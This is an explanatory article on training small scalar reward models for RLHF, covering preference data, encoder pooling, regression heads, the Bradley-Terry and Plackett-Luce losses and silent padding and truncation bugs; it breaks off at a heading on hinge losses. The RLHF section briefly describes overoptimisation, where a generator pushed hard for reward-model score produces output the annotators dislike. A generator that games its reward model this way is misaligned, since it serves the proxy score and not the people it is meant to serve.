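# Training scalar reward models with regression heads on small preference datasets

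## What is a scalar reward model, and why train a small one?

A scalar reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the response's score. It scores each response without comparing it to others. Developers train it on human judgements so that responses people prefer score higher than responses they reject. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes such models as proxies that turn examples of human preference into a number other software can use.

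The best-known reward models have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and were trained on tens of thousands of human judgements. A team with one narrow task and a modest budget can use the same method to train a network of a few hundred million parameters on far fewer judgements, though there is less evidence for how well it works at that scale.

### One comparison, from annotator to score

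In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a young man asks for tips before a date at the beach. In one candidate summary, he is going with a girl he met a few days ago and wonders what to bring. In another, he is cycling to his first date ever, nervous and excited. An annotator reads the post and both summaries and picks one. If she picks the cycling summary, the resulting comparison consists of a prompt (the post), a preferred response (the cycling summary) and a rejected response (the other summary). She doesn't score the summaries or explain her choice.

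Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that move information between tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the language model GPT-2 for the same purpose, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 36 layers.

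A few thousand comparisons are too few to teach a network to read, so developers start from a pretrained one. Pretraining is long training on a very large body of ordinary text, where the right answers come from the text itself. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task. Pretrained networks come in two main kinds. A decoder, such as GPT, Llama or Qwen, learns to predict the next token, and each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. An encoder, such as BERT, DeBERTa or ModernBERT, lets every token attend to every other, and typically learns by filling in masked tokens. Decoders are the natural choice for generating text, but a reward model doesn't generate text, so either kind can be used.

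Developers add a regression head to the network, a new layer (or a few) that turns one output vector into a single unbounded number, the score. Stiennon and colleagues used one linear layer with random starting weights, so the first scores are arbitrary. If the preferred cycling summary scores 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4, the margin, which is the preferred score minus the rejected one, is −0.3 when it should be positive. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the margin is low, so the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to increase the margin. After thousands of such steps on many different posts, the model can score a summary that no annotator has seen. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores after training so that the human-written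 reference summaries averaged zero.

A regression head outputs a single unbounded number and can be trained with various losses, although in statistics "regression" usually suggests fitting numerical targets by squared error. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same network to judge how well captions fit images. One learned from 9,988 ratings by squared error. The other learned from 9,988 comparisons with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the preferred item's score is a full point higher. Their rank correlations with human ratings (Kendall's τ) were 0.811 and 0.800, respectively. Linear correlation dropped further, from 0.908 to 0.874, as expected when labels give only the order of items and not the distance between them. The researchers derived the comparisons from averaged ratings, so the experiment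 isolates the effect of the training method but doesn't test whether people compare more reliably than they rate.

### Why people compare instead of grading

A grade from one to five is useful only if annotators share a standard and apply it consistently over hundreds of items. Comparing two items doesn't require such a standard. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes this argument for dialogue, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) makes it for perceptual qualities such as image quality. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Ziegler and colleagues noticed the same in early experiments with text.

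Controlled measurements partly support them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had fifteen experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each category of painting. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, reliability between raters was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, and people finished each page about six seconds sooner when comparing. Minni and colleagues also report faster and more consistent work from eight raters who compared captioned images. However, in at least eight of their ten test pairs, the two items differed by about two points or more on a five-point scale, so the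 result provides little evidence about closely matched items.

Machine translation is the only purely textual task among these studies, and its results don't clearly favour comparisons. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), raters agreed with one another about equally in both formats. Krippendorff's α, on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.231 for five-point ratings and 0.239 for comparisons. Correcting for differences in how raters used the scale raised the figure for ratings to 0.282. Raters were more consistent with their own earlier judgements when making comparisons (0.509) than when giving ratings (0.401). *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons after inconsistent raters and disputed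 items were removed. Both papers describe the same filters and probably use the same data, so they count as one finding. Even so, a team that labels text has little reason to assume that comparisons will be more reliable, and it could test both formats on its own task in a pilot.

Comparisons have a second advantage, mainly in training. Christiano and colleagues tried fitting the task's true numerical rewards, which contain no human error, by squared error instead of using comparisons. Comparisons worked much better in simulated robotics, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

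Comparisons, however, yield only a ranking in arbitrary units, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, ratings are needed to tell whether the top item is good or merely the best of a poor lot. People also disagree when they make comparisons. On a sample of the Reddit summaries, the OpenAI researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and their trained annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. A second competent judge would therefore reverse roughly a quarter of the labels in such a dataset.

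### Where the method came from

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on their two strengths. Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same idea for tournaments in the 1920s, and Elo chess ratings follow it too. The model estimates each item's strength from that item's own wins and losses, so it cannot estimate the strength of an item that has never been compared, which is an important limit when the items are texts.

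Search engines had to rank documents that had never been compared with each other, and the field of learning to rank developed a way to do this. RankNet, which Microsoft Research introduced in 2005, uses a neural network to compute a document's strength from features of the query and the document. It learns from pairs in which one document is the better match. Stiennon and colleagues credit this line of work as the source of their approach to reward modelling.

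Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better behaviour. A network fitted to their choices provided the reward as the program continued training and produced new clips for people to judge. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, although nobody had written a reward for that behaviour.

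Two years later Ziegler and colleagues put a scalar head on a GPT-2 decoder with 774 million parameters. Their annotators chose the best of four continuations, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. For their main experiments, Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs and used decoders of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Lambert gives a small linear head on a decoder's final hidden state as today's default, and this design comes directly from these projects. Much of the practical advice about reward models therefore comes from work on decoders, and each point needs checking before it is applied to encoders.

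### What the score is for

A scalar reward model gives each response a score, so candidates can be ranked by sorting their scores. Ranking sixteen candidates takes sixteen runs of the model, one per response, whereas a model that takes two responses at a time would need 120 runs to compare every pair. The most common form of ranking is best-of-n, in which a generator produces n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training of the generator. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare their reward model with ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by the reward model did, and at a much lower level of quality.

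To filter a dataset, developers score every example, perhaps text that another model wrote, and discard the lowest-scoring ones. Applying one cut-off to all prompts is riskier than ranking. If every training comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the loss depends only on the differences between their scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so the loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt avoids this problem.

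In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score guides the training of the generator itself. The generator writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues rewarded each summary y of a post x with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the generator now gives to the summary, π₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages the generator from drifting into kinds of text that the reward model never met. Annotators preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter generator to the human-written references 61% of the time. A generator ten times larger, trained only to imitate reference summaries, managed 43%. When the researchers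 weakened the penalty and pushed harder for a high score, quality fell again, and in the end the score ran opposite to the annotators' preferences. This failure goes by the name of overoptimisation, and it applies to best-of-n as well when n grows large.

### Why small models and small datasets

People take much longer to compare texts than video clips. Christiano and colleagues' annotators took three to five seconds per comparison of clips, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which took thousands of annotator hours. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, and 5,000 would take about 150 hours. When only specialists can judge the answers, a project may be able to collect only a few thousand comparisons.

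A smaller reward model also takes less compute to run. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) notes that a large reward model's compute is a one-off requirement in RLHF, because developers use the model only during training. A system that filters data continuously, routes work between agents or scores several candidates for every user request must run the reward model on each call. Pan fine-tuned ModernBERT encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons. Three 400-million-parameter models, one each for conversation, reasoning and safety, averaged 86.4% correct, against 91.0% for a decoder-based model with 70 billion parameters. They matched the large model on reasoning (91.2% against 90.6%) but did much worse on conversation (78.8% against 89.7%).

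Those figures show that small encoders can represent much of what separates better answers from worse ones. They do not apply directly to scalar reward models, because Pan's encoders take both responses in a single input and pick the better one. The large model did not have the other response in its input, and Pan acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. She also tried the conventional classification head on the encoder's output and found that it performed clearly worse.

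Her results favour narrow tasks. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three domains reached only 75.6%, while three specialists with 150 million parameters each reached 78.4%. Experiments by Ziegler and colleagues suggest that narrow tasks also need less data. They needed 5,000 human choices to steer a generator towards cheerful or vividly descriptive prose, after which people preferred its output to the untuned model's at least 86% of the time. They collected 60,000 for summarisation, but the generator learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source.

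Here, a small preference dataset has between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of comparisons. The 700 judgements used for the simulated robots are near the bottom of that range. Ziegler's 5,000 choices are in the middle, since picking the best of four responses gives three comparisons, or 15,000 in total. The full Reddit collection, with 64,832 comparisons, is above the range.

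## How does a pretrained encoder produce a single score?

An encoder outputs one vector per token, but the regression head takes one vector for the whole text, so a pooling rule has to reduce the token vectors to one.

OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the model card of a DeBERTa encoder, includes an example that scores one answer to "Explain nuclear fusion like I am five" in two lines of code, one for the tokenizer and one for the model. Those two lines hide most of the choices described below.

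### Joining the prompt and the response

The OpenAssistant script passes the question and the answer to the tokenizer separately, and the tokenizer joins them. In BERT's format, the row contains a classification token, the question, a separator token, the answer and a second separator. According to the BERT pages of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the classification token is used to classify a whole sequence. BERT also gives each token a type that distinguishes the first text from the second. In PaddleNLP's version of the code, each token's starting vector is the sum of vectors for the token, its position and its type.

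Decoders rarely use this kind of separator. Developers usually join the prompt and response with a chat template, which marks each speaker's turn with fixed text, and then add an end-of-text token.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Three are special tokens, which leaves 509 for the prompt and response, and longer pairs must be truncated. Cutting from the end of the joined text is the worst choice because it removes the response first, and the response is the only part that differs within a comparison. The usual setting for pairs in the Transformers library removes tokens from whichever text is longer at that moment. This protects short responses, but the model may then score two responses against different versions of the same prompt. For example, if a prompt has 400 tokens and its two responses have 100 and 300, the first pair fits in full, but the second is 191 tokens too long and is cut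 to about 255 tokens of each text. Limiting every prompt to a fixed length, such as 300 tokens, avoids this and leaves room for at least 209 tokens of each response.

Texts in a batch differ in length, but the array that holds them is rectangular, so the software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. A second array, the attention mask, has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token.

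A batch of 16 comparisons contains 32 texts. If each text is 512 tokens long, an encoder with a hidden size of 768 returns a 32 × 512 × 768 array, about 12.6 million numbers. Pooling reduces this to 32 × 768, or one vector per text. The head turns each vector into a score, and the difference between the two scores in each comparison gives 16 margins.

### Pooling many vectors into one

The simplest way to reduce an encoder's output to one vector is to keep the vector of the first token, the classification token, and drop the rest, as BERT's standard code does. That vector can carry information from the whole text because every token can attend to every other.

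Mean pooling averages the vectors of all real tokens, using the mask to exclude padding. If the head is linear, the resulting score equals the average of the scores the head would give each token separately. Prompt tokens count as much as response tokens, so with a 400-token prompt and a 20-token response, the response supplies under 5% of the vectors in the average. Attention reduces this imbalance because the prompt's vectors also carry information about the response. A developer can also restrict the average to response tokens.

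ModernBERT's classifier supports both rules, using the first token by default and the mean as an option, according to the ModernBERT pages of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The documentation also describes a sliding attention window of 128 tokens in some layers. In those layers, the first token can't attend to a response that starts several hundred tokens later, so it depends on the layers with full attention for information about the response. This is a reason to try the mean on long inputs, but not proof that the mean is better.

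*reward-model-from-scratch*, by narinzar, put a linear head on DistilBERT with masked-mean pooling and trained it on 1,158 comparisons. The model ranked all 289 held-out comparisons correctly, though the only source for this result is an individual's model card. A program generated the comparisons and labelled the longer and more polite response as preferred. That rule is so easy to learn that the result can't show which kind of pooling works better on human judgements. Since pooling adds no parameters, a team can train with each kind and compare the results on its own held-out data.

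In a decoder, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The first token's vector is therefore the same in every text that begins with that token, and first-token pooling would give all those texts the same score. Averaging would include vectors from early tokens, which don't attend to most of the response. Only the last token attends to the whole text, so Lambert gives the last non-padding token, usually the end-of-text token, as the default.

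### What a decoder outputs before the last token

The output of a decoder's head halfway through a response is close to noise, although the head can be applied at any token and could in principle estimate the final score there. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models from seven decoders with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 90% of a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. The ordinary models ranked between 83.9% and 93.5% of held-out comparisons correctly using scores at the final token, but only 48.0% to 60.1% using scores at the middle of each response, where chance is 50%. Ordinary training uses only the final output, so it doesn't train the earlier outputs to be useful.

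Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, trains the output at token k to be the expected final score given the text so far:

r(x, y₀…ₖ) = E[r(x, y) | x, y₀…ₖ].

Here x is the prompt, y the full response and y₀…ₖ its first part. The method adds two penalties to the usual loss. One is the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between each score and the next. In both, the later score is a fixed target, so training moves only the earlier score towards it.

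With the penalties, accuracy at the middle token rose to between 57.6% and 88.9%, and accuracy at the final token stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary model's. The abstract describes a rise from 50% to 88.9%, but the 32-billion-parameter model that reached 88.9% started at 60.1%. The smallest models gained less, with the 0.6-billion-parameter model rising from 48.0% to 63.5% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 52.3% to 57.6%. The penalties also need small weights. When Nikulkov gave the first penalty a weight of 1 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, final-token accuracy fell from 92.6% to 72.8%, while a weight of 0.01 did no harm.

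In one example, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response has 10 where 8 belongs. The ordinary model's scores fluctuate throughout, while the modified model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct ones follow. The modified model's intermediate scores are forecasts of how the response will end up, based on how such responses usually continue. Nikulkov found that these forecasts only approximate the true expectation, but they were good enough to replace a separate network that reinforcement learning normally needs to predict future reward. Removing that network reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

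None of this applies directly to encoders. An encoder's vector for a token in the middle of the input also reflects the tokens after it, so applying the head there doesn't score the first half alone. Scoring a partial response requires a separate run on the shortened text. The ordinary model with a single output is enough for choosing among finished responses, since the extra training left final accuracy about the same.

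### The regression head

The plainest head is one linear layer. It computes

r = w·h + b,

where h is the pooled vector of 768 numbers, w is a vector of 768 learned weights and b is one learned number, the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The head therefore has 769 parameters. Geometrically, w is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and a response scores higher the further its vector lies along that direction.

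The bias adds the same constant to every score, so it cancels in the margin, and a loss that depends only on margins gives it no gradient. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) omits the bias and writes the reward as the end token's vector times a d × 1 matrix, where d is the width of the decoder. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave 1.23 to a short, accurate answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to a wordy, less accurate one. The margin is 2.15, but we can't tell from the two scores whether accuracy or brevity produced it.

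Many ready-made classes insert a dense layer between pooling and the final output. A dense layer that turns 768 numbers into 768 new ones has 768 × 768 weights and 768 biases, or 590,592 parameters. A nonlinear function follows it because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one.

The classes in Transformers differ in what they add:

- BERT's class passes the first token through a dense layer and a tanh function, then through dropout and the final linear layer. As AllenNLP's *bert_pooler* documentation points out, the tanh layer is part of the pretrained BERT model. Only the last 769 parameters are new.
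- DistilBERT has no such pretrained layer. Its class adds a new dense layer, a nonlinearity, dropout and the final linear layer, which makes 591,361 new parameters. narinzar's model skips the class and uses a bare linear head.
- DeBERTa's class also has a square dense layer with dropout. It appears both in Microsoft's *Source code for DeBERTa.deberta.pooling* (2019) and in Hugging Face's *modeling deberta*, a modified copy of the library's file.
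- ModernBERT's default settings give its classifier a GELU nonlinearity, no dropout and no bias. Without biases, a square dense layer has 589,824 parameters.

Transformers lists any weights missing from the checkpoint when it loads a model. A developer can read there which layers start from random values.

The default number of labels matters as much, because the last layer has one output per label and a reward model needs exactly one output. In a forum thread titled *What is default value for number of labels in BertForSequenceClassification?*, a user rebuilding the TensorFlow version of the class had not set the number and found two outputs. Setting it to one gives a scalar head, but can also make the library default to a squared-error loss, so the training code has to supply its own loss.

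The extra layer lets the head combine features in ways that a single direction can't. For example, if high detail is good in a technical answer but bad in a greeting, a linear head needs the encoder to have already combined the level of detail with the type of response. When the encoder is also being trained, its own layers can learn to do that, so the extra layer offers little new capability, yet it adds more than half a million random weights that must be trained on labels carrying at most one bit of information each. The case for a larger head is stronger when the encoder stays frozen, because no other part of the model can adapt.

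There is little direct evidence on whether a larger head helps. In the discussion of *Add ModernBERT to Transformers* (2024), by warner-benjamin, the developers reverted a larger head because they had no evidence that it helped. That head was for labelling individual tokens, though, so the decision is weak evidence about scoring preferences. With a few thousand comparisons, the sensible starting point is either a bare linear head or BERT's version, which includes a pretrained layer. A larger head is worth keeping only if its improvement on held-out comparisons exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

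### Starting weights

The new weights in the regression head need starting values. The usual method, described in DeBERTa's documentation, is to draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation set in the configuration, commonly 0.02.

If the entries of h are about 1 in size, as they roughly are after the normalisation step that ends many encoders, weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a width of 768 give first scores with a standard deviation of about 0.02 × √768, or 0.55. Weights with a standard deviation of 1 would raise that to about 28. To keep the scores' standard deviation near 1 at any width d, a developer can set the weights' standard deviation to 1/√d, which is 0.036 for a width of 768.

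The model's first scores are random, so it helps to keep them small. The usual loss for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss, applies a sigmoid to the margin (the preferred response's score minus the other's) to get a probability, then takes the negative logarithm. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693. With a random margin of −5, the model initially gives the wrong answer a probability above 99%, and the loss is 5.01. Early training then has to undo these random errors, and the large corrections pass back into the encoder and can damage what it learned in pretraining.

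The weights w of a linear head can also start at exactly zero. All scores are then zero, and the first step updates only the head, because the gradient to the encoder is multiplied by w. The encoder begins to learn at the second step. With either initialization, the first loss in the training log should be close to 0.69. A much higher loss suggests that the head's initial weights are too large.

### Dropout and the margin

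Dropout sets a randomly chosen share p of the numbers in a layer to zero at each training step and divides the rest by 1 − p, so the average stays the same. This discourages the network from relying on any single feature. In a reward model, dropout also affects the margin between the two responses' scores, because different numbers are normally set to zero for each response.

For dropout just before a linear head, the variance that it adds to one score is

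p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²,

and the variances for the two responses add up. With p = 0.1 and the starting values above, the sum is about 0.31, each score gets a variance of 0.034, and the margin gets a standard deviation of about 0.26. Two copies of the same response, whose true margin is zero, would therefore typically differ by about a quarter of a point. Dropout inside the encoder adds more noise of the same kind.

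Dropout noise affects close comparisons most, because a good answer and a slightly better one to the same prompt tend to have similar vectors and a small margin. If the true margin is 0.2, noise of this size reverses the order in about 22% of passes. Using the same dropout mask for both responses would remove most of the noise from the head, since the shared part of the two vectors then cancels in the subtraction. Setting dropout to zero removes all of it, and ModernBERT's defaults already do so. But dropout also guards against overfitting, which is a greater risk on small datasets, so training both with and without it is worthwhile.

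Dropout must be off when the trained model scores responses. If it stays on, the same response gets a different score on each run, and best-of-n selection depends partly on chance.

### Scoring a pair, and errors that raise no warning

The whole procedure fits in a few lines. The pseudocode below uses a BERT-type encoder, first-token pooling and a fixed allowance for the prompt.

```
MAX_LENGTH = 512
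PROMPT_LIMIT = 300
RESPONSE_LIMIT = MAX_LENGTH - PROMPT_LIMIT - 3   # 3 special tokens

function build_input(prompt, response):
    p = first PROMPT_LIMIT tokens of prompt
    y = first RESPONSE_LIMIT tokens of response
    return [classification] + p + [separator] + y + [separator]

function score(tokens):
    H = encoder(tokens)        # one 768-number vector per token
    h = H[0]                   # first-token pooling
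    return dot(w, h) + b       # one number

turn dropout off
a = build_input(prompt, preferred)
c = build_input(prompt, rejected)
if a == c: report the comparison and skip it
margin = score(a) - score(c)
```

The check for identical inputs catches pairs that truncation has made the same, either by removing both responses or by cutting them before the point where they differ. The margin is then zero, the loss is 0.693 and, without dropout, the gradients of the two scores cancel exactly. The model learns nothing from the pair, but training runs normally, so the error is hard to notice without the check. A team should count these pairs before training, along with those in which only a few tokens of the response remain. The OpenAssistant script sets no length limit or truncation rule, so anyone who adapts it for long texts has to add them.

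Padding causes another error. Lambert's sample code finds the last real token by adding up the attention mask and subtracting one, which works when the padding is on the right. But if a five-token text has three padding tokens on its left, the real tokens are at positions 3 to 7, counting from zero, and the formula gives position 4, the second real token. A decoder's output there reflects only two tokens of text. Code that always takes the final position works with padding on the left, but with padding on the right it returns a padding token for every text except the longest in the batch. Nikulkov's accuracy at the middle token was close to chance, which suggests how much a wrong position can reduce accuracy.

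Padding can also cause pooling errors in encoders. BERT's pooling code takes position zero, which holds padding if the padding is on the left. Hugging Face notes that because DeBERTa represents relative positions, it doesn't need padding on the right as BERT does. But a pooling rule that takes position zero still needs the classification token to be there. Scoring a short text alone, then in a batch with a much longer one, tests for all these errors. With dropout off, the two scores should agree up to rounding.

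A lost separator is harder to detect because the output looks normal. It happens when code joins the prompt and response into one string before tokenizing them. The model then has to infer where the response begins, which is difficult if the prompt contains a draft answer or a quoted conversation. A model trained this way may still learn something, but the damage is greater if the separator is used in training and missing in later scoring, because the model then receives a format that was absent from its training data. Printing one tokenized example from each of the training and scoring programs and comparing them is enough to find the fault.

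Other settings can also differ between training and use. The serving library vLLM defaults to first-token pooling for classifiers of this type, so a developer who trained with mean pooling must check that the server uses it too. Length limits are even easier to mismatch. A model trained on texts cut at 512 tokens may later receive texts of 2,000. BERT fails with an error at that length, but an encoder with relative positions can return a score without an error, even though its training included no inputs that long. If the limit is instead shorter in use than in training, it cuts off the ends of responses that the model learned to score in full. narinzar's checkpoint stores the maximum length next to the weights, so the scoring program can load it and nobody has to remember it. The pooling rule and the prompt allowance should be stored in the same file.

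## Which loss turns ranked examples into scores?

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss, which follows from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, or a close variant of it.

### From a probability to a loss

In the Bradley-Terry model, if response A has a positive strength p and response B a positive strength q, then

P(A preferred to B) = p / (p + q).

A response three times as strong as its rival therefore wins 75% of the time. A regression head can output negative numbers, so the strength is set to the exponential of the score. With scores a and b, p = eᵃ and q = eᵇ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by eᵃ gives

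P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)) = σ(a − b),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training then looks for the weights that make the collected labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to minimise. For one comparison with margin m, the loss is

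L = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^−m).

Lambert gives both forms, which are mathematically equal. Coding either one directly can fail, because in 32-bit arithmetic, at a margin of −200, the sigmoid rounds to zero and e²⁰⁰ is too large to store. PyTorch's built-in log-sigmoid function, which Lambert's sample code uses, avoids both errors.

### What one comparison does to the scores

Suppose the preferred response scores 0.4 and the rejected one −0.1. The margin is 0.5, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474.

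The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)). Gradient descent therefore pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force, 1 − σ(m), which is 0.378 here. If the scores could move freely, a step of size 0.1 would take them to 0.438 and −0.138 and raise the probability to 0.640. In a network, the step changes the weights θ instead, and the gradient is

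∇L = −(1 − σ(m)) × (∇r(preferred) − ∇r(rejected)),

where ∇r is the gradient of a score with respect to θ. Other texts share those weights, so their scores move too, and this is how the model learns to score responses that no annotator has compared.

If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the force 0.622, about 1.65 times as strong. The gap widens quickly as margins grow:

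| Margin | Probability of the label | Loss | Force on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The gradient with respect to the score gap is thus about twenty times as large for a badly misordered pair as for one the model orders correctly by the same gap. Its magnitude never exceeds 1, which limits the harm a single wrong label can do.

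Without the logarithm in the loss, the model would hardly learn from its worst mistakes. Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the labels is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. The gradient of the probability with respect to the margin m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is only 0.007 at m = −5. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − σ(m), which is 0.993 at the same margin.

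The loss also makes the size of a margin meaningful. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, the average loss on that pair reaches its minimum of 0.562 at a margin of log 3, or 1.10, where the model's probability is also 75%. Most small datasets, however, have only one label per comparison. A network that can fit every label then lowers its training loss by widening margins, from 0.049 at a margin of 3 to 0.002 at 6, and its probabilities become overconfident. Temperature calibration, which rescales the scores after training, can correct this.

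### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response. Adding it to both scores leaves the probability unchanged:

σ((a + c(x)) − (b + c(x))) = σ(a − b).

The labels therefore don't determine c(x). Its value comes from the starting weights and from how the network shares weights between prompts.

Raw scores from a reward model can be misleading. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large NVIDIA reward model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in its comparison. Keeping only responses above zero would have discarded nearly everything, including most of the good answers. A threshold of −15 would not fix the problem, since a score of −14 may be the best available for one prompt and the worst for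 another.

Two common remedies do less than they appear to. The first is a centring penalty, an option in Hugging Face's training library TRL, which adds λ(a + b)² to the loss of each comparison, with a small weight λ. If the scores a and b are 5.4 and 4.9 and λ is 0.01, the penalty is 1.06. Lowering both scores by 5.15 removes the penalty and keeps the margin at 0.5. The penalty depends on the sum of the scores and the Bradley-Terry loss on their difference, so the two conflict only through the network's shared weights. The penalty keeps scores from drifting to extreme values, but it also pulls the average of every pair towards zero, whether both answers are excellent or useless. A score above zero then means that an answer is better than the usual alternative for its prompt, but the answer may still be bad.

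The other remedy is to recentre scores after training by subtracting the average score of some reference set from every score, as Stiennon and colleagues did. This gives reinforcement learning a convenient starting value but doesn't make scores easier to compare across prompts. To do that, a developer can generate several responses to each prompt and subtract that prompt's average score. The result measures how far a response's score exceeds what the generator usually achieves on that prompt.

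### Rankings of more than two responses

A ranking of K responses to one prompt contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The simplest approach is to apply the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair.

OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions, on pairs drawn from rankings of 4 to 9 responses per prompt. According to Lambert, the reward model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled into the dataset individually. With K responses to a prompt, each response belongs to K − 1 pairs, so one response out of nine takes part in eight separate updates during a single pass. OpenAI instead put all of a prompt's pairs into the same batch and averaged their losses, so that each prompt contributed one update and prompts with more responses didn't dominate. Grouping also saves computation, because the model scores each of the nine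 responses once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs. Processing the pairs separately would require 72 runs.

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the model's scores are 1.2, 0.5, 0.7 and −0.4. The model has B and C the wrong way round. The six pairs give:

| Pair | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| A over D | 1.6 | 0.184 |
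| B over C | −0.2 | 0.798 |
| B over D | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| C over D | 1.1 | 0.287 |

The average is 0.415. When the forces on each response are added up and divided by six, the update pushes A's score up with a force of 0.146, B's up with 0.085, C's down with 0.113 and D's down with 0.118. B rises even though it loses to A, because its misordered pair with C pushes it up more than its pair with A pushes it down.

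The Plackett-Luce loss treats the ranking as a series of choices instead. The annotator picks the best of four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of a response is its strength divided by the total strength of those still available. In the example, the strengths are 3.32, 1.65, 2.01 and 0.67, and the three choices have probabilities

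3.32/7.65 = 0.434, 1.65/4.33 = 0.381 and 2.01/2.68 = 0.750.

Their product is 0.124, so the loss is −log 0.124 = 2.09. A model that gave all four responses the same score would assign each of the 24 possible rankings a probability of 1/24, for a loss of 3.18. With only two responses, Plackett-Luce is identical to Bradley-Terry. Lambert says this loss was used for Starling, an early family of chat models trained with RLHF.

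The two approaches differ in how much evidence they count in a ranking. Six independent pairs could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent rankings, because the rest contain cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The pairwise loss therefore treats the labels as more independent than they are, though averaging within each prompt reduces the effect. Pairs do make incomplete rankings easy to handle, since a developer can leave out the pairs that the annotator called a tie. If the annotator names only the best of four responses, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, the natural loss is the first Plackett-Luce factor, which is 0.835 in this example.

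### Hinge losses and strength of preference

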